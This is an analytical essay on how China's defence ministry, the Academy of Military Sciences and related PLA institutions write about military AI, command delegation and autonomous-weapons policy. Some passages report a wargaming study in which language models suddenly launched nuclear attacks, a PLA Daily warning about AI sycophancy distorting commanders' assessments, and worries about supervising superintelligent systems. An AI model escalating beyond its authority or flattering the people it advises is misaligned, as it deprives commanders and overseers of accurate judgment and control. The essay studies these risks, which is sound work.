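# China's Ministry of National Defense and the Academy of Military Sciences on Military AI

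## Who writes and who speaks for the Chinese military on AI

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is the armed force of the Chinese Communist Party. For about a decade, its officers and scholars have published books, journal articles and newspaper columns on how artificial intelligence will change war. The PLA keeps its strategy and doctrine secret, so foreign governments and analysts rely heavily on this open literature to judge what China intends. The texts come from several institutions with different jobs, and how much weight a text deserves depends a good deal on which institution produced it, but foreign governments and analysts often credit the texts simply to "PLA scholars".

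### The chain of authority

The Central Military Commission (CMC), a joint Party and state body chaired by Xi Jinping, commands the PLA. Three institutions below it do most of the research and teaching related to AI. The Academy of Military Sciences (AMS), founded in 1958, writes military theory and, since a 2017 reform, also develops defence technology. The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) is the PLA's main science and engineering university. The National Defense University trains senior officers. Writers usually call it China's NDU to distinguish it from the Pentagon's university of the same name.

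The Ministry of National Defense (MND) is outside this chain. It belongs to the State Council, China's cabinet, and it handles military diplomacy and speaks publicly for the PLA. In March 2026, for example, it called for human control over battlefield AI, according to *PLA Watch #18* (Morris, Gao and Cheng, 2026). The ministry commands no forces, and AMS does not report to it. AMS takes its assignments from the CMC and sends its reports back there, according to *China's "New" Academy of Military Science*, a 2019 China Brief article by Joel Wuthnow, a China specialist at the American National Defense University. This remained the case after the reform lowered the academy's bureaucratic grade by one step. A ministry spokesperson's answer and an AMS scholar's article therefore come from separate organizations, and neither binds the other.

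The title of defence minister carries little military authority by itself. Two earlier ministers, Wei Fenghe and Li Shangfu, also sat on the CMC, and their military authority came from that seat. The current minister, Admiral Dong Jun, has no seat. *Defense Minister Dong Jun Leading Contender for CMC Seat* (Tran and Zhang, February 2026) describes him as a strong candidate for one. Purges have opened seats by shrinking the commission from seven members in 2023 to two, Xi and General Zhang Shengmin, according to the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research centre. Zhang Shengmin was still the only general on it in late October, according to ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026).

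### The remaking of the academy

Before 2017, the people who wrote the PLA's operating rules had little if any contact with its engineers. Wuthnow links this separation to a gap in the academy's 2013 strategy textbook, which contained almost nothing on how AI, robotics or big data might matter to strategy. The gap was also partly due to the newness of some of the technologies.

In July 2017 Xi presented new flags to the leaders of AMS, NUDT and China's NDU, and told AMS to integrate military theory closely with science and technology. AMS then absorbed six institutes from the PLA's old general departments. The institutes covered medicine, systems engineering, chemical defence, defence engineering, military law and defence innovation. AMS regrouped its existing theorists into two more institutes, one for the study of war and one for political work.

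The important addition to AMS for AI was the defence innovation institute (国防科技创新研究院), which its researchers usually call the National Innovation Institute of Defense Technology in English-language papers. It has an AI research centre and a companion centre for unmanned systems. Its English name is easy to confuse with NUDT's, but an author who gives this affiliation works for AMS.

The Central Military Commission appointed Yang Xuejun, a computer scientist, as president of the Academy of Military Sciences. He had been chief designer of the Tianhe-1 supercomputer and had run the National University of Defense Technology since 2011. The academy also began hiring young civilian specialists, 120 of them in 2017, and signed research partnerships with civilian universities and the space industry.

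It is less clear how far the two communities actually merged. In May 2018 PLA Daily, the CMC's official newspaper, credited AMS with more than 3,300 research tasks under way and over 100 reports to higher authorities, but these figures come from the army's own press and only count activity. A new joint operations laboratory in the war institute, which built models for simulating campaigns in computer-assisted wargames, was a better sign of integration. About eighteen months after the merger, however, people at AMS told Wuthnow that scholars still worked largely within their own communities, at scattered sites in and outside Beijing, and examples of cooperation between institutes were scarce. In the same China Brief article, Wuthnow proposed checking whether experts from different institutes publish together as a test of integration, which outsiders can still do.

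### Who leads AMS, and whether the purges reached it

As of late 2026, Yang is still publicly listed as the academy's president. Ling Huanxin has served since June 2023 as its political commissar, the Party officer who leads alongside the president. Both Yang and Ling are full generals.

Neither of the AMS's two generals appears among the sixteen officers whose disciplinary cases the Party's Central Committee approved on 29 October 2026, according to Xinhua's *中国共产党第二十届中央委员会第五次全体会议公报* (2026), the official communiqué of its Fifth Plenum. However, Lin, Hart and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think* that investigations of senior officers often take months and sometimes up to a year, and that a plenum has to review the cases of Central Committee members and alternates. Up to February, they had counted 36 generals and lieutenant generals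 officially purged since 2022, and another 65 missing or possibly purged. Of 47 officers who were full generals in 2022 or were promoted to that rank later, 41 were in one of these two groups. With rates this high, absence from one list does not establish that the AMS leadership escaped the purges, though no official announcement names either general.

The purges certainly reached institutions around the academy. One of the sixteen is Zhao Xiaozhe, a vice admiral and former director of the CMC's Science and Technology Commission, which steers military research. In August, Caixin's *Ex-Directors of China's Military Tech Commission Lose Elite Academic Titles* (2026) had reported that Zhao and another head of the commission had disappeared from the membership lists of China's top academies without announcement. In March, the Chinese Academy of Engineering had dropped three defence specialists,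 in radar, nuclear engineering and missile guidance, as Morris and colleagues recorded. The database of officers that CSIS (2026), a Washington think tank, compiled for the study by Lin and colleagues covers only lieutenant generals and above, so it cannot show what has happened to more junior researchers, who write most of the texts on AI.

### Mechanized, informatized, intelligentized

Nearly all of those texts rely on a three-stage scheme. Mechanization equips a military with tanks, warships and aircraft. Informatization (some translators write "informationization") links these platforms through sensors, networks and computers, so that units share one picture of the battlefield and can strike precisely. The third stage, intelligentization (智能化), uses AI throughout sensing, command and weapons. PLA authors sometimes use the term more broadly. Wuthnow's summary of their usage also includes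 nanotechnology, biotechnology and hypersonic missiles, so a passage about "intelligentized" forces is not always about AI.

Scholars were using the word "intelligentization" before the leadership adopted it. It entered Party policy in October 2017, when Xi called for faster development of military intelligentization in his report to the 19th Party Congress. The government was more guarded in its July 2019 defence white paper, which described war as moving towards its informatized form, with intelligentized war only coming into view, and admitted that the PLA had not yet finished mechanizing. The 14th Five-Year Plan, which the legislature adopted in March 2021, called for developing mechanization, informatization and intelligentization together. Because the PLA is working on all three at once, a call for intelligentization may come from a force that still lacks basic networking. The next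 Party Congress, in 2022, kept up the emphasis. 杉浦 (Yasuyuki Sugiura), in *中国共産第20回全国代表大会における国防政策方針と中国人民解放軍上層部の人事動向*, a study from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, lists readiness for intelligentized war among the Congress's defence aims, alongside nuclear deterrence.

### What each kind of publication is worth

The military strategic guidelines are China's actual military strategy, and the CMC has not published them in recent years. Everything a foreign reader can obtain ranks below them, roughly in this order:

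| Publication | Who issues it | Standing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Military regulations | CMC | Binding on the PLA, though the public may see only a summary |
| Defence white papers | State Council, from AMS drafts | Government policy, in general terms and with foreign readers in mind |
| *Science of Military Strategy* | AMS or China's NDU, depending on the edition | Teaching text for senior officers |
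| *China Military Science* | AMS | Scholarly journal; articles argue their authors' views |
| PLA Daily | CMC | Authorized for print; a signed column is still one author's argument |
| Technical papers | Researchers at AMS, NUDT and elsewhere | Evidence of research interests, not of policy |

The textbook causes the most confusion because two institutions publish a book under the same title. AMS issued editions in 1987, 2001 and 2013. China's NDU issued its own in 1999 and 2015, and revised the 2015 edition in 2017 and again in August 2020. Foreign writers cite the 2020 revision on intelligentized warfare, but usually credit it to AMS by mistake. A team under Lieutenant General Xiao Tianliang, then deputy commandant of China's NDU, coordinated that revision. PLA contacts have suggested to Wuthnow that the two institutions may now divide the work, with China's NDU covering strategy and AMS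 the lower levels of war.

In a 2021 China Brief article, *What I Learned From the PLA's Latest Strategy Textbook*, Wuthnow compared the 2017 and 2020 versions of the textbook and classed them as doctrinal teaching materials, not doctrine. They are still worth reading closely because their writers probably had access to classified documents, including the strategic guidelines, and because the students are officers of senior colonel rank and above. In the 2020 postscript, the editors justify the revision partly by the shift from informatization to intelligentization. Most of the chapters on individual services now list intelligentized equipment as something to develop. But the chapter on war planning is still framed around "informationized local wars", in which intelligentized features are becoming steadily more apparent. Wuthnow concluded that the book did not fundamentally rethink strategy.

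The wording of the 2020 edition keeps AI within an older concept of war. *Codifying intelligentized warfare* (Mayer, 2025) overlooks that wording and calls the edition a decisive doctrinal turn that makes intelligentized warfare the dominant paradigm of future conflict. The chapter on war planning does not support this claim, which also treats a syllabus as if it were an order.

PLA Daily is also hard to place, because its editors use it both to pass on decisions, as in a series explaining a new regulation, and to air ideas, as in a scholar's signed essay on robot swarms. The newspaper is close to power. The officer biographies in *China's Emerging Military Leadership* (2026), from the Indian research centre CCAS, show that a former president of the newspaper, Zhang Yutang, is now a deputy director of the CMC's Political Work Department. Nothing appears in PLA Daily without authorization,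 but permission to publish an essay means that the idea is acceptable, not that the PLA has adopted it.

### How a theory becomes doctrine

New rules govern how the ideas in such an essay reach a manual. On 22 January 2026 the state news agency Xinhua announced the Regulations on Military Theory Work, which took effect on 1 March. The PLA has not released the full text, but Tang (2026), in *PLA Reshapes Military Theory Development System for Future Warfare*, reconstructed the regulations' substance from the announcement, an explanation by the MND's spokesperson and a series of PLA Daily articles. The spokesperson explained the system to the public even though the ministry does not run it, which is a fair example of the division of labour.

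In the process Tang describes, units first report problems in operations, readiness or force development that existing theory does not solve. These requests go up the chain of command for approval, together with data from troop experiments and training. Managers turn approved requests into research projects, which they either open to competition or assign directly to a unit with the right expertise. Each project then goes through initiation, proposal review, research, validation and final acceptance. The PLA plans evaluation panels that combine recognized authorities, peers in the field and likely users of the results. Party committees have overall responsibility, research units are responsible for their projects, and the "key clients" are responsible for applying the results.

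Once a theory is accepted, the PLA still has to turn it into operational concepts and doctrine, and may have to adjust units and equipment to match. Tang would then expect several months to a year of training before the force could use the theory.

The regulations respond to complaints the PLA has made about its own scholars. Xi asked for an advanced system of operational theory in 2018 and was still pressing for one at a conference on military theory in October 2024. Articles in PLA Daily criticize researchers for setting their own agendas, chasing quick results and exaggerating them, and blame barriers between the services for separating theory from operational experience. By the PLA's own account, much of its theory has not been meeting the needs of its forces, which is a reason not to read its published literature on AI as a plan. The regulations list the "winning mechanisms" of informatized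 and intelligentized warfare among the subjects for study, which implies that the PLA regards them as unsettled. The regulations also provide a separate track to protect early, unproven theories that might win little recognition at first.

This is the system on paper, and the PLA is still drafting the subordinate rules. "Dissipative warfare" (耗散战) shows how long a concept can be discussed without becoming doctrine. Its proponents hold that victory under intelligentized conditions depends more on driving the enemy's forces into disorder than on using up their material. PLA Daily published discussions of it in 2023, in 2025 and again on 31 March 2026, a month after the regulations took effect. Tang still lists it as an idea to watch, not as doctrine.

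## How much of command PLA writers would give to machines

PLA writers broadly agree that AI should help commanders see the battlefield and prepare plans, but they disagree about how much of the decision to leave to it. Military writers in many countries describe command as a cycle in which a force observes, orients itself, decides and acts. The side that completes the cycle faster forces its opponent to respond to a situation that has already changed. Software can take over any part of this cycle. A person may be in the loop, approving each action; on the loop, supervising with the power to intervene; or out of the loop once the system is running.

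### The case for delegation

The argument for wide delegation starts with speed. Satellites, drones and radars produce more data than a staff can read. If AI turns that data into a usable picture within seconds, the slowest step becomes the officer studying the picture and choosing a response, and an opponent who has automated that step will act first.

AI's role in command is a common theme in PLA Daily. *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (Takagi, 2025), by a Japanese army colonel, surveys all of the roughly 370 articles on military theory that the newspaper published in 2023. Of these, 132 (a little over a third) mention intelligentization. Forty discuss AI in military decision-making, compared with 27 on unmanned weapons, 14 on influencing what people think and 10 on battlefield awareness.

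Some of the writers in the survey expect AI to take over decision-making in three phases:

1. AI improves human decisions. A commander preparing for a mission might ask a language model about similar wars in the past.
2. The commander gives guidance, and the model writes the reconnaissance plan, the fire plan or the whole operational plan.
3. AI works through the entire process from planning to combat and dominates decisions on the battlefield.

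They think the third phase is likely. They note that language models have outscored 90% of candidates in the US bar exam and 99% in a national biology olympiad, and infer that the models may come to surpass most commanders. This inference is weak because exam candidates don't face an enemy trying to mislead them.

They also draw an analogy with the game of Go. The program AlphaGo learned from human games, and its successor AlphaZero beat it after learning only by playing against itself. They infer that an AI could likewise learn to fight without studying human wars, and that perhaps only another AI could then defeat it. If so, an army that kept a human making the decisions would lose. But the AI would need a simulator that reproduces war as accurately as a Go program reproduces Go, and no army has one. Other writers in Takagi's survey doubt that the computing is feasible, arguing that a system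 would need quantum computers to learn within minutes or seconds, fast enough to keep up with a battle.

Another argument draws on China's position as a latecomer. A country that trails in an established technology can catch up with the leader, or pass it, when the technology changes. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, a former director of the CMC's Science and Technology Commission, called this "overtaking on the curve" (弯道超车). The idea suits the PLA, whose most ambitious goal is to match or exceed the US military by mid-century, according to *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026). The argument supports investing early in AI, but it does not by itself show that AI should make command decisions, because a latecomer could also overtake with better tools for human commanders.

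Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, head of the PLA's Army Engineering University, combined the two arguments in a 2026 article in the AMS journal *China Military Science*. Bloomberg reported on the article in August, and InternetUA's *Китайські військові підтверджують провідну роль штучного інтелекту у майбутніх війнах* (2026) is a Ukrainian version of that report. Zhu wants the PLA to collect battlefield data on a huge scale and analyse it in real time. Algorithms would then produce the best plans, and AI would automate decisions as events unfold. The aim is to stay ahead of the enemy in awareness, command decisions and psychological warfare. Zhu also argues that China can gain relatively large strategic advantages from fairly small investments, such as those in unmanned systems and anti-ship ballistic missiles.

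In the same journal, a group from the Army Engineering University and NUDT made a more modest proposal to strengthen joint decision-making by humans and machines, with algorithms that help commanders process information and develop their plans. The evidence that the two articles disagree over whether to automate commanders or assist them is weak, because the word "automate" comes from a translation of a news summary, and Zhu also writes of the PLA working together with machines. As Bloomberg described them, neither article specifies which decisions a commander must keep.

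### The case for the commander

The main argument against giving command to machines is that only a person can be responsible for a war. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, cites a 2025 PLA Daily article saying that AI cannot settle who holds command authority, because only a human commander can bear the risk and the responsibility.

In 2021, PLA Daily ran a debate on whether "unmanned" systems would take the leading role in future wars, which Metcalf (2022) summarizes in *The PRC considers military AI ethics*. Liang presented intelligent weapons as the latest step in a long effort to improve military capability, and expected unmanned systems to eventually conduct nearly all combat, with very few human casualties. Hong replied that people would always design the systems, start the wars and command the operations, and that more intelligent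 weapons would even require more high-level commanders. Hong also wanted humans to keep the "right to fire", partly because fighting from a distance makes it easier to decide to go to war.

Hong's and Liang's positions are compatible, although Metcalf calls them nearly polar opposites and infers that the PLA was still undecided. Hong accepts that the battlefield confrontation may be unmanned and insists only that people control it, while Liang, in Metcalf's summary, is mostly predicting who will do the fighting. The editors left the matter open and told readers to keep working on it.

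Other writers doubt that the machines would be good enough. Many of the articles in Takagi's survey concern data. Civilian AI has succeeded with large, well-labelled datasets, but reconnaissance and intercepted communications arrive without labels, and the enemy uses camouflage and deception to mix false information with true. Current systems rely on correlations, so they learn the wrong lessons from such material. A language model can give only random answers about military matters missing from its training data. An enemy may also corrupt the data deliberately. PLA writers are considering similar measures against their opponents. In April 2026, a commentary that Liu Zhen reported for the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, suggested "anti-AI" strategies to disrupt an enemy's automated chain of attack.

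Some authors in the survey warn that operations could move faster than political leaders can respond, so that a crisis escalates without anyone intending it. They see the pause for human decisions, which advocates of delegation want to remove, as a safeguard.

Rong and Hu's *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (2025), which PLA Daily published that January, examines both cases in the most depth. Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng work at the College of Joint Operations of China's NDU, and Hu was the chief designer of the PLA's first large-scale computer wargaming system. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI on a par with human intelligence, would do more than improve existing weapons. They expect it to favour the attacker so strongly that striking first becomes the best defence.

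Rong and Hu then present delegation as a dilemma. If commanders keep the authority to fire, AGI weapons lose much of their deterrent effect. If commanders hand it over, machines with no relation to human life will decide who dies. They cite a wargaming study in which language models suddenly launched nuclear attacks, even from a neutral posture, and they doubt that people could supervise a system more intelligent than themselves. They conclude that AI must remain under human control and that nobody can outsource ethical, political and command questions to it. They do not explain how an army that keeps control would recover the lost deterrence. The article had no visible follow-up. Its English translator notes that PLA discussion in 2025 and 2026 moved on to practical matters such as procurement and the use of DeepSeek's models.

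Keeping a human in charge may also be less of a safeguard than it appears. In June 2026 PLA Daily warned of AI sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear, as Liu Zhen reported in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*. The article attributes this to training methods and feedback from human users. A sycophantic model could distort an assessment or leave out alternatives to support a choice the commander had already made. The commander would still have full authority but no independent check on mistakes.

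Arguments for keeping human commanders that rest on poor data or unreliable machines weaken as the technology improves. Some of the writers Takagi cites acknowledge this, expecting humans to remain supreme for the foreseeable future or until AI surpasses human intelligence. The argument that a human must be responsible for decisions does not depend on how capable the machine is. But commanders already answer for their subordinates' decisions, so they might also answer for a machine's. They would then need to understand the machine well enough for that responsibility to be more than a formality.

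### A division of labour in the command post

Most PLA descriptions of AI in command involve human–machine teaming, which divides a task between people and software. In PLA Daily, *用好AI为战斗力赋能，“虚拟战场”越来越接近实战* (Zhang Kejin, Li Bingfeng and Mao Zhipeng, 2026) describes an exercise in which a Rocket Force brigade defended its position against a simulated drone. The commander judged the threat and ordered the unit to its highest state of readiness. When jamming failed, the software corrected the aim for wind, humidity and the target's movement. An "intelligent" opposing force played the enemy, and the system scored each team's reactions afterwards. Similarly, Semafor's *China’s military unveils AI system for coordinating air strikes* (2026) reports that an air-strike planning system that China unveiled in August 2026 helps commanders and pilots prioritize targets and allocate resources.

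The best-known recent example is an assistant for battalion commanders. Huang Bo of NUDT led a team from the university and the PLA that published the work in the journal *Command Control & Simulation* on 12 March 2026. The fullest English account is CW Pakistan's *China Deploys Battlefield AI Command System That Outperforms Human Commanders* (2026). The assistant combines language models with live battlefield data. It filters out the unimportant parts of fragmentary reports from several sources and assembles the rest into an account of what is happening. It then shows the commander where the main dangers are and what information is still missing.

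This is roughly the work of an experienced staff officer. The battalion commander still chooses a course of action and gives the orders. But the assistant takes over part of command by selecting which reports the commander sees. An officer cannot weigh a danger if the software has filtered out the reports of it.

The team tested it in a simulated amphibious landing, with troops and armour pushing inland from a beachhead. The five military experts who took part had served for 12 years on average and had experience in research on amphibious warfare. The main result was a 43% gain in speed, but accounts differ on what the researchers compared. According to CW Pakistan, the command team acted 43% faster than before, which would measure how much the assistant helps people and support teaming the two. The Defense Post's *China Says AI Outperformed Human Commanders With 90% Accuracy in Simulation*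 reports that the AI made decisions 43% faster than experienced commanders, which would support replacing them.

Even the size of the gain is unclear. Cutting the time by 43% would shorten a ten-minute decision to 5.7 minutes, while raising the speed by 43% would shorten it only to about seven. Either way, the figure doesn't measure whether the decisions were better.

CW Pakistan describes the other figure, an accuracy of over 90%, as the assistant's recall of vital data under electronic jamming, while The Defense Post describes it as accuracy in identifying relevant information. Neither measures the rate of correct decisions. The test used five experts and one scenario, so it shows at most that the assistant can speed up work in a simulated command post.

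It is also not established that battalions use the system. CW Pakistan calls it deployed because the team has built it into a command platform that can support a battalion, while The Defense Post describes it as being tested. The Defense Post bases its account on the South China Morning Post, and there is some reason to treat that newspaper's reporting with caution. Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* disputed an earlier SCMP story that used a paper in the same journal to link a commercial language model to a PLA laboratory.

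PLA researchers have given machines much more authority in simulation. In 2024 a team at the Joint Operations College of China's NDU, led by the senior engineer Jia Chenxing, described a "virtual commander" with supreme authority over all the services in computer wargames. It imitates a human commander's experience and habits of thought, including their flaws. The South China Morning Post reported in *Chinese scientists create and cage world’s first AI commander* that the researchers confined it to the laboratory. This system is the PLA's most complete known example of machine command, and it was built at the same college from which Rong and Hu insisted on human control.

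### Counting the promises of human control

Lim, a professor of international relations at Aoyama Gakuin University in Tokyo, searched more than 145,000 PLA Daily articles from January 2018 to June 2026 and selected about 57,000 on AI, command or Party control. He then counted those that explicitly gave the final decision, or responsibility for it, to a human commander.

| | 2018 | 2025 | Growth |
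| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Articles mentioning AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems | 967 | 2,513 | 2.6 times |
| Of these, articles affirming the commander's final authority | 45 | 153 | 3.4 times |
| Share | 4.7% | 6.1% | 1.3 times |

Lim defines the affirming articles as a subset of those on AI and command, so dividing one count by the other gives a valid share. The share of articles on AI and command that affirmed human authority rose by only about 1.4 percentage points between 2018 and 2025. Articles linking AI to command roughly tripled over the same years, which accounts for most of the increase in affirming articles from 45 to 153. The other 94% of articles do not necessarily favour machine command, since a report on a drone exercise, for example, may have no reason to discuss authority.

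Lim acknowledges the limits of his method. Keyword counts show how often a newspaper uses a certain framing, not what each article argues. A search could count an article that merely describes American rules on keeping a human in the loop, and could miss one that defends the commander in unusual words. It also gives a stock sentence the same weight as a whole essay. The counts reflect the institution's public position rather than what officers believe.

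Lim concludes that replacing commanders with AI gets almost no support in the newspaper. That fits what its writers say about authority today, but it is too strong a claim about their forecasts, because Takagi found 2023 articles in the same newspaper that foresee AI dominating battlefield decisions.

### Do the purges make machines more attractive?

Lim uses these counts in a larger argument about Xi. In January 2026 the MND announced investigations of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, whom Lim describes as the last two men at the top of the PLA with substantial operational experience. He argues that Xi distrusts his commanders, removes them and hopes that AI will make up for the loss, while the army's newspaper maintains that commanders are irreplaceable. Before those investigations, Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA’s New Revolution in Military Affairs*, had raised the possibility that the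 leadership might turn to AI-enabled command to get around disloyalty if corruption persisted among senior officers.

The motive is plausible. Lim pointed out that one meeting of the Central Committee could refill the CMC, but when the committee later met in October 2026, the seats stayed empty, so Xi does seem willing to tolerate the vacancies. In July he had also called for wider military use of AI and autonomous technology.

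Nothing on the public record shows that the purges caused the PLA's pursuit of AI in command. Intelligentization became Party policy in 2017, years before the current purges reached the high command. Armies without purges want the same tools. InternetUA notes that the United States used AI to help plan its air campaign against Iran. Xi is also investing in human commanders, and the Rocket Force exercise uses AI to produce better officers. In April 2026 he opened the first training programme for senior officers from across the military (Morris, Gao and Cheng 2026, *PLA Watch 19*). The purges may well add to the appeal of AI in command, but the PLA would probably be pursuing it without them.

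Lim's second point, about data, is stronger. Officers who have watched their superiors disappear have reason to report what their leaders want to hear. Disciplinary rules that the CMC issued at the end of 2025 warn against "false war-preparedness" and fabricated training results, so the leadership knows that units misreport. Any AI that relies on readiness reports, logistics records or personnel files will take in any falsehoods in them. Systems that work mainly from sensors, such as those for targeting or undersea tracking, are much less exposed to this problem.

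PLA Daily writes about the quality of AI data and about data fabrication, but Lim found no article that connected military misreporting under political pressure with the data that AI depends on. He found some 340 articles on AI and the quality of its data, and the term for data fabrication (数据造假) appeared 24 times in the first half of 2026, up from six in all of 2025. He acknowledges that censorship could explain the gap as well as ignorance could. The purges would thus make AI command both more attractive to Xi and less reliable, especially in systems that rely on what people report, as the battalion assistant does.

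## Military ethics and the ministry's public position on human control

When Metcalf surveyed the field in 2022, the PLA had no public policy on the ethics of military AI. PLA scholars have published a few articles on the subject, and China's Foreign Ministry and the MND have issued a longer series of statements. Most endorse some form of human control of weapons, but they differ on how much is enough. One possible standard is that a person must approve every strike. Another is that someone need only be able to call the weapon off, which is the only concrete test in China's official papers.

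### What the scholars worry about

Cai and three colleagues at AMS, specialists in AI and intelligentized systems, published a wide-ranging list of risks in 2019. Metcalf, who translated it, picks out five ethical concerns:

- If an algorithm makes the choices, someone has to decide what rules an unmanned vehicle should follow.
- If the PLA relies heavily on commercial AI, data on its personnel could leak and show an enemy where it is weak.
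- Military law does not settle who is accountable when an intelligent weapon destroys a civilian target by mistake.
- A superintelligence might evolve by itself and come to control or even enslave humanity.
- One side might send only machines to fight against people.

Metcalf thinks each of these implies a fear of systems acting independently or unexpectedly. The superintelligence and the mistaken strike do, but a data leak is an ordinary security failure, and an all-machine force could be doing exactly what its commanders ordered.

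The other military authors also worry about accountability. In a 2021 article on lethal autonomous weapons, written with PLA funding, Zhang and Yang of NUDT see three basic problems: an algorithm has to distinguish between targets, military need has to be weighed against collateral damage, and removing people from the decision to kill leaves a "responsibility gap". The gap arises because we normally blame people for harm they intended or should have foreseen. If a weapon picks a target that neither its operator nor its designer expected, neither may meet that condition, and punishing the weapon makes no sense.

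Wu and Qiao, whose institution Metcalf does not give, warned of a different failure in PLA Daily in April 2020, an "ethical black hole" in intelligentized warfare. If a design flaw, software defect or operating error made a smart weapon "short-circuit", designers, producers, managers, users and supervisors would all share the blame, leaving too many people each with a small part of the responsibility. Making one person answerable in advance would help with both problems, but only if that person can influence what the weapon does.

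Wu and Qiao also expect intelligent weapons to make war more frequent. They argue that efficient weapons and short campaigns lower the threshold for fighting and numb the public to it, and that an opponent without such weapons may turn to terrorism. They add that soldiers who spend a long time on a virtual battlefield may lose their moral bearings. Hong made the same point in the 2021 debate on unmanned forces, citing the civilians killed by American drones.

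Zhang and Yang propose combining humans and machines to keep the safety and stability of human judgement while still gaining from automation. They call this the best weapon system at present, so it is unclear what they would recommend if machines came to judge better than people. The combination closes the responsibility gap only if the human has enough time and information to refuse a strike.

It's hard to tell how far any of this is advice to the PLA. Zhang and Yang's article cites only works published outside China. Metcalf says that because recommending policy is the Party's prerogative, researchers who worry about accountability conventionally summarize foreign scholars who share that worry. That may be right, but an ordinary review of the foreign literature would look the same.

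Zhu Qichao, who directs a think tank on defence technology strategy at NUDT, is more direct about policy. In *军用人工智能国际安全治理亟待加强*, a column for the Chinese news site Huanqiu, Zhu and Wang Wenjia called for stronger international governance of military AI. They wrote it just after the first international summit on the subject, held in The Hague in 2023, where China and the United States were among the more than 60 countries that signed a call to action.

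Zhu's *AI Empowerment of National Security* (2025) covers national security in general, but parts of it concern command. Zhu describes a shift from human-centred decisions towards a "symbiosis" in which data and algorithms drive decisions and people supervise, and says that in some settings, including the deployment of troops, AI already acts as a "decision-making subject". Zhu warns that the opacity of these systems could defeat political accountability, and recommends explainable algorithms, ethical review and UN talks on controlling the militarization of AI. This kind of supervision puts a human on the loop, which is looser control than the human "right to fire" that Hong defended. But Zhu is mostly describing a worldwide trend, often with American examples, and does not propose a rule for the PLA.

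### China's proposals at the United Nations

China developed its official position mainly at the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. In April 2018 its delegation called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. When campaigners asked what the ban would cover, the delegation said China supported banning the use of such weapons but not their development or production, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018). The American legal publication Lawfare pointed out that a position paper China released a few days earlier did not support any ban and described autonomous weapons very narrowly.

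On 13 December 2021 Li Song, China's disarmament ambassador, submitted the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021), which Xinhua (2021) described as the country's first proposal for regulating military AI. The paper asks countries to keep the relevant weapons under human control and ensure that people can suspend them at any time. It states that humans remain the "final subject of responsibility" and that governments should train operators and set up ways to hold people accountable. It also states that countries, major ones in particular, should not seek "absolute military advantage".

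Metcalf cites the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, who calls such documents "more aspirational than actionable". The Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, read the paper as Beijing's attempt to present itself as a responsible power. Both criticisms are mostly fair, since the paper contains no timetable, no means of verification and no specific promise about China's own weapons. The demand for suspension is an exception, because an engineer can check whether a weapon has a working abort channel.

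That demand is missing from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), a submission to the UN General Assembly that promotes a "people-centered approach" to military AI. China probably has not dropped the idea, because the submission keeps human control and human responsibility and refers approvingly to the 2021 paper. On its own, however, the submission does not explain what "human control" requires.

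### Five conditions for a ban

China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), the most detailed official text, proposes prohibiting "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulating "acceptable" ones. Unacceptable weapons have five characteristics. The table applies these to two imaginary drones that search an area for armoured vehicles and attack any they find without human approval. Only the first drone has a radio link, through which an operator can call off the attack.

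| Characteristic | Drone with abort link | Drone without link |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lethality: a payload sufficient to kill | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomy: no human intervention or control during the entire task | Arguable | Yes |
| No way to terminate the operation once it has started | No | Yes |
| Indiscriminate killing, regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | No | No |
| Evolution: the weapon learns and expands its functions beyond human expectations | No | No |

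China suggests a legal instrument that would ban only weapons "with all of the five characteristics", modelled on the treaty's protocol on blinding lasers. It describes the list as "not limited to" these five, so negotiators could add to it, but nothing in the text allows a ban on a weapon that meets only three or four. *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), a glossary from CISS at Tsinghua University, likewise states that unacceptable weapons should meet all five.

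An abort link alone therefore exempts a weapon from the proposed ban. The first drone would still be exempt if the manufacturer no longer restricted it to armoured vehicles and let its software rewrite itself in flight. Both drones are nevertheless lethal autonomous weapons in the ordinary sense of the term, because they select and attack targets without further human action.

China's 2018 position paper used the five characteristics to describe lethal autonomous weapons in general. The 2022 paper uses them to define unacceptable weapons and leaves the general definition open. Foreign accounts that call the characteristics "China's definition" of lethal autonomous weapons therefore slightly oversimplify the 2022 position, though they are correct about 2018.

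Some weapons also fit neither group. To be acceptable, a weapon must always be under human control, humans must be able to suspend it at any time, and it must comply with the laws of war. The second drone fails that test because nobody can stop it, but it doesn't count as unacceptable either, because it attacks only vehicles and doesn't evolve. The first drone could also fall outside both groups if an enemy jammed its link. China does not explain how to treat such cases.

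China favours a narrow ban. It argues that autonomy in one part of an attack, such as finding the target, does not by itself make a weapon indiscriminate, so a general prohibition could take away legitimate means of defence. China also wants negotiators to distinguish offensive from defensive systems, and weapons against equipment from weapons against people. These distinctions are reasonable, but the narrow ban would restrict China and other countries very little. The laws of war already forbid attacks that do not distinguish between soldiers and civilians, and few commanders would want a weapon that they could not stop and that changed in ways they did not expect.

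Much therefore depends on the rules for acceptable weapons, and China would let each country decide on its own measures for these. A drone that chooses its own targets could count as acceptable even if one operator were watching several dozen such drones, as long as the operator could stop each one at any time and the attacks were lawful. The Tsinghua glossary is stricter. It notes that "meaningful human control" is not an official military term and explains it as human confirmation at critical points, including just before a strike.

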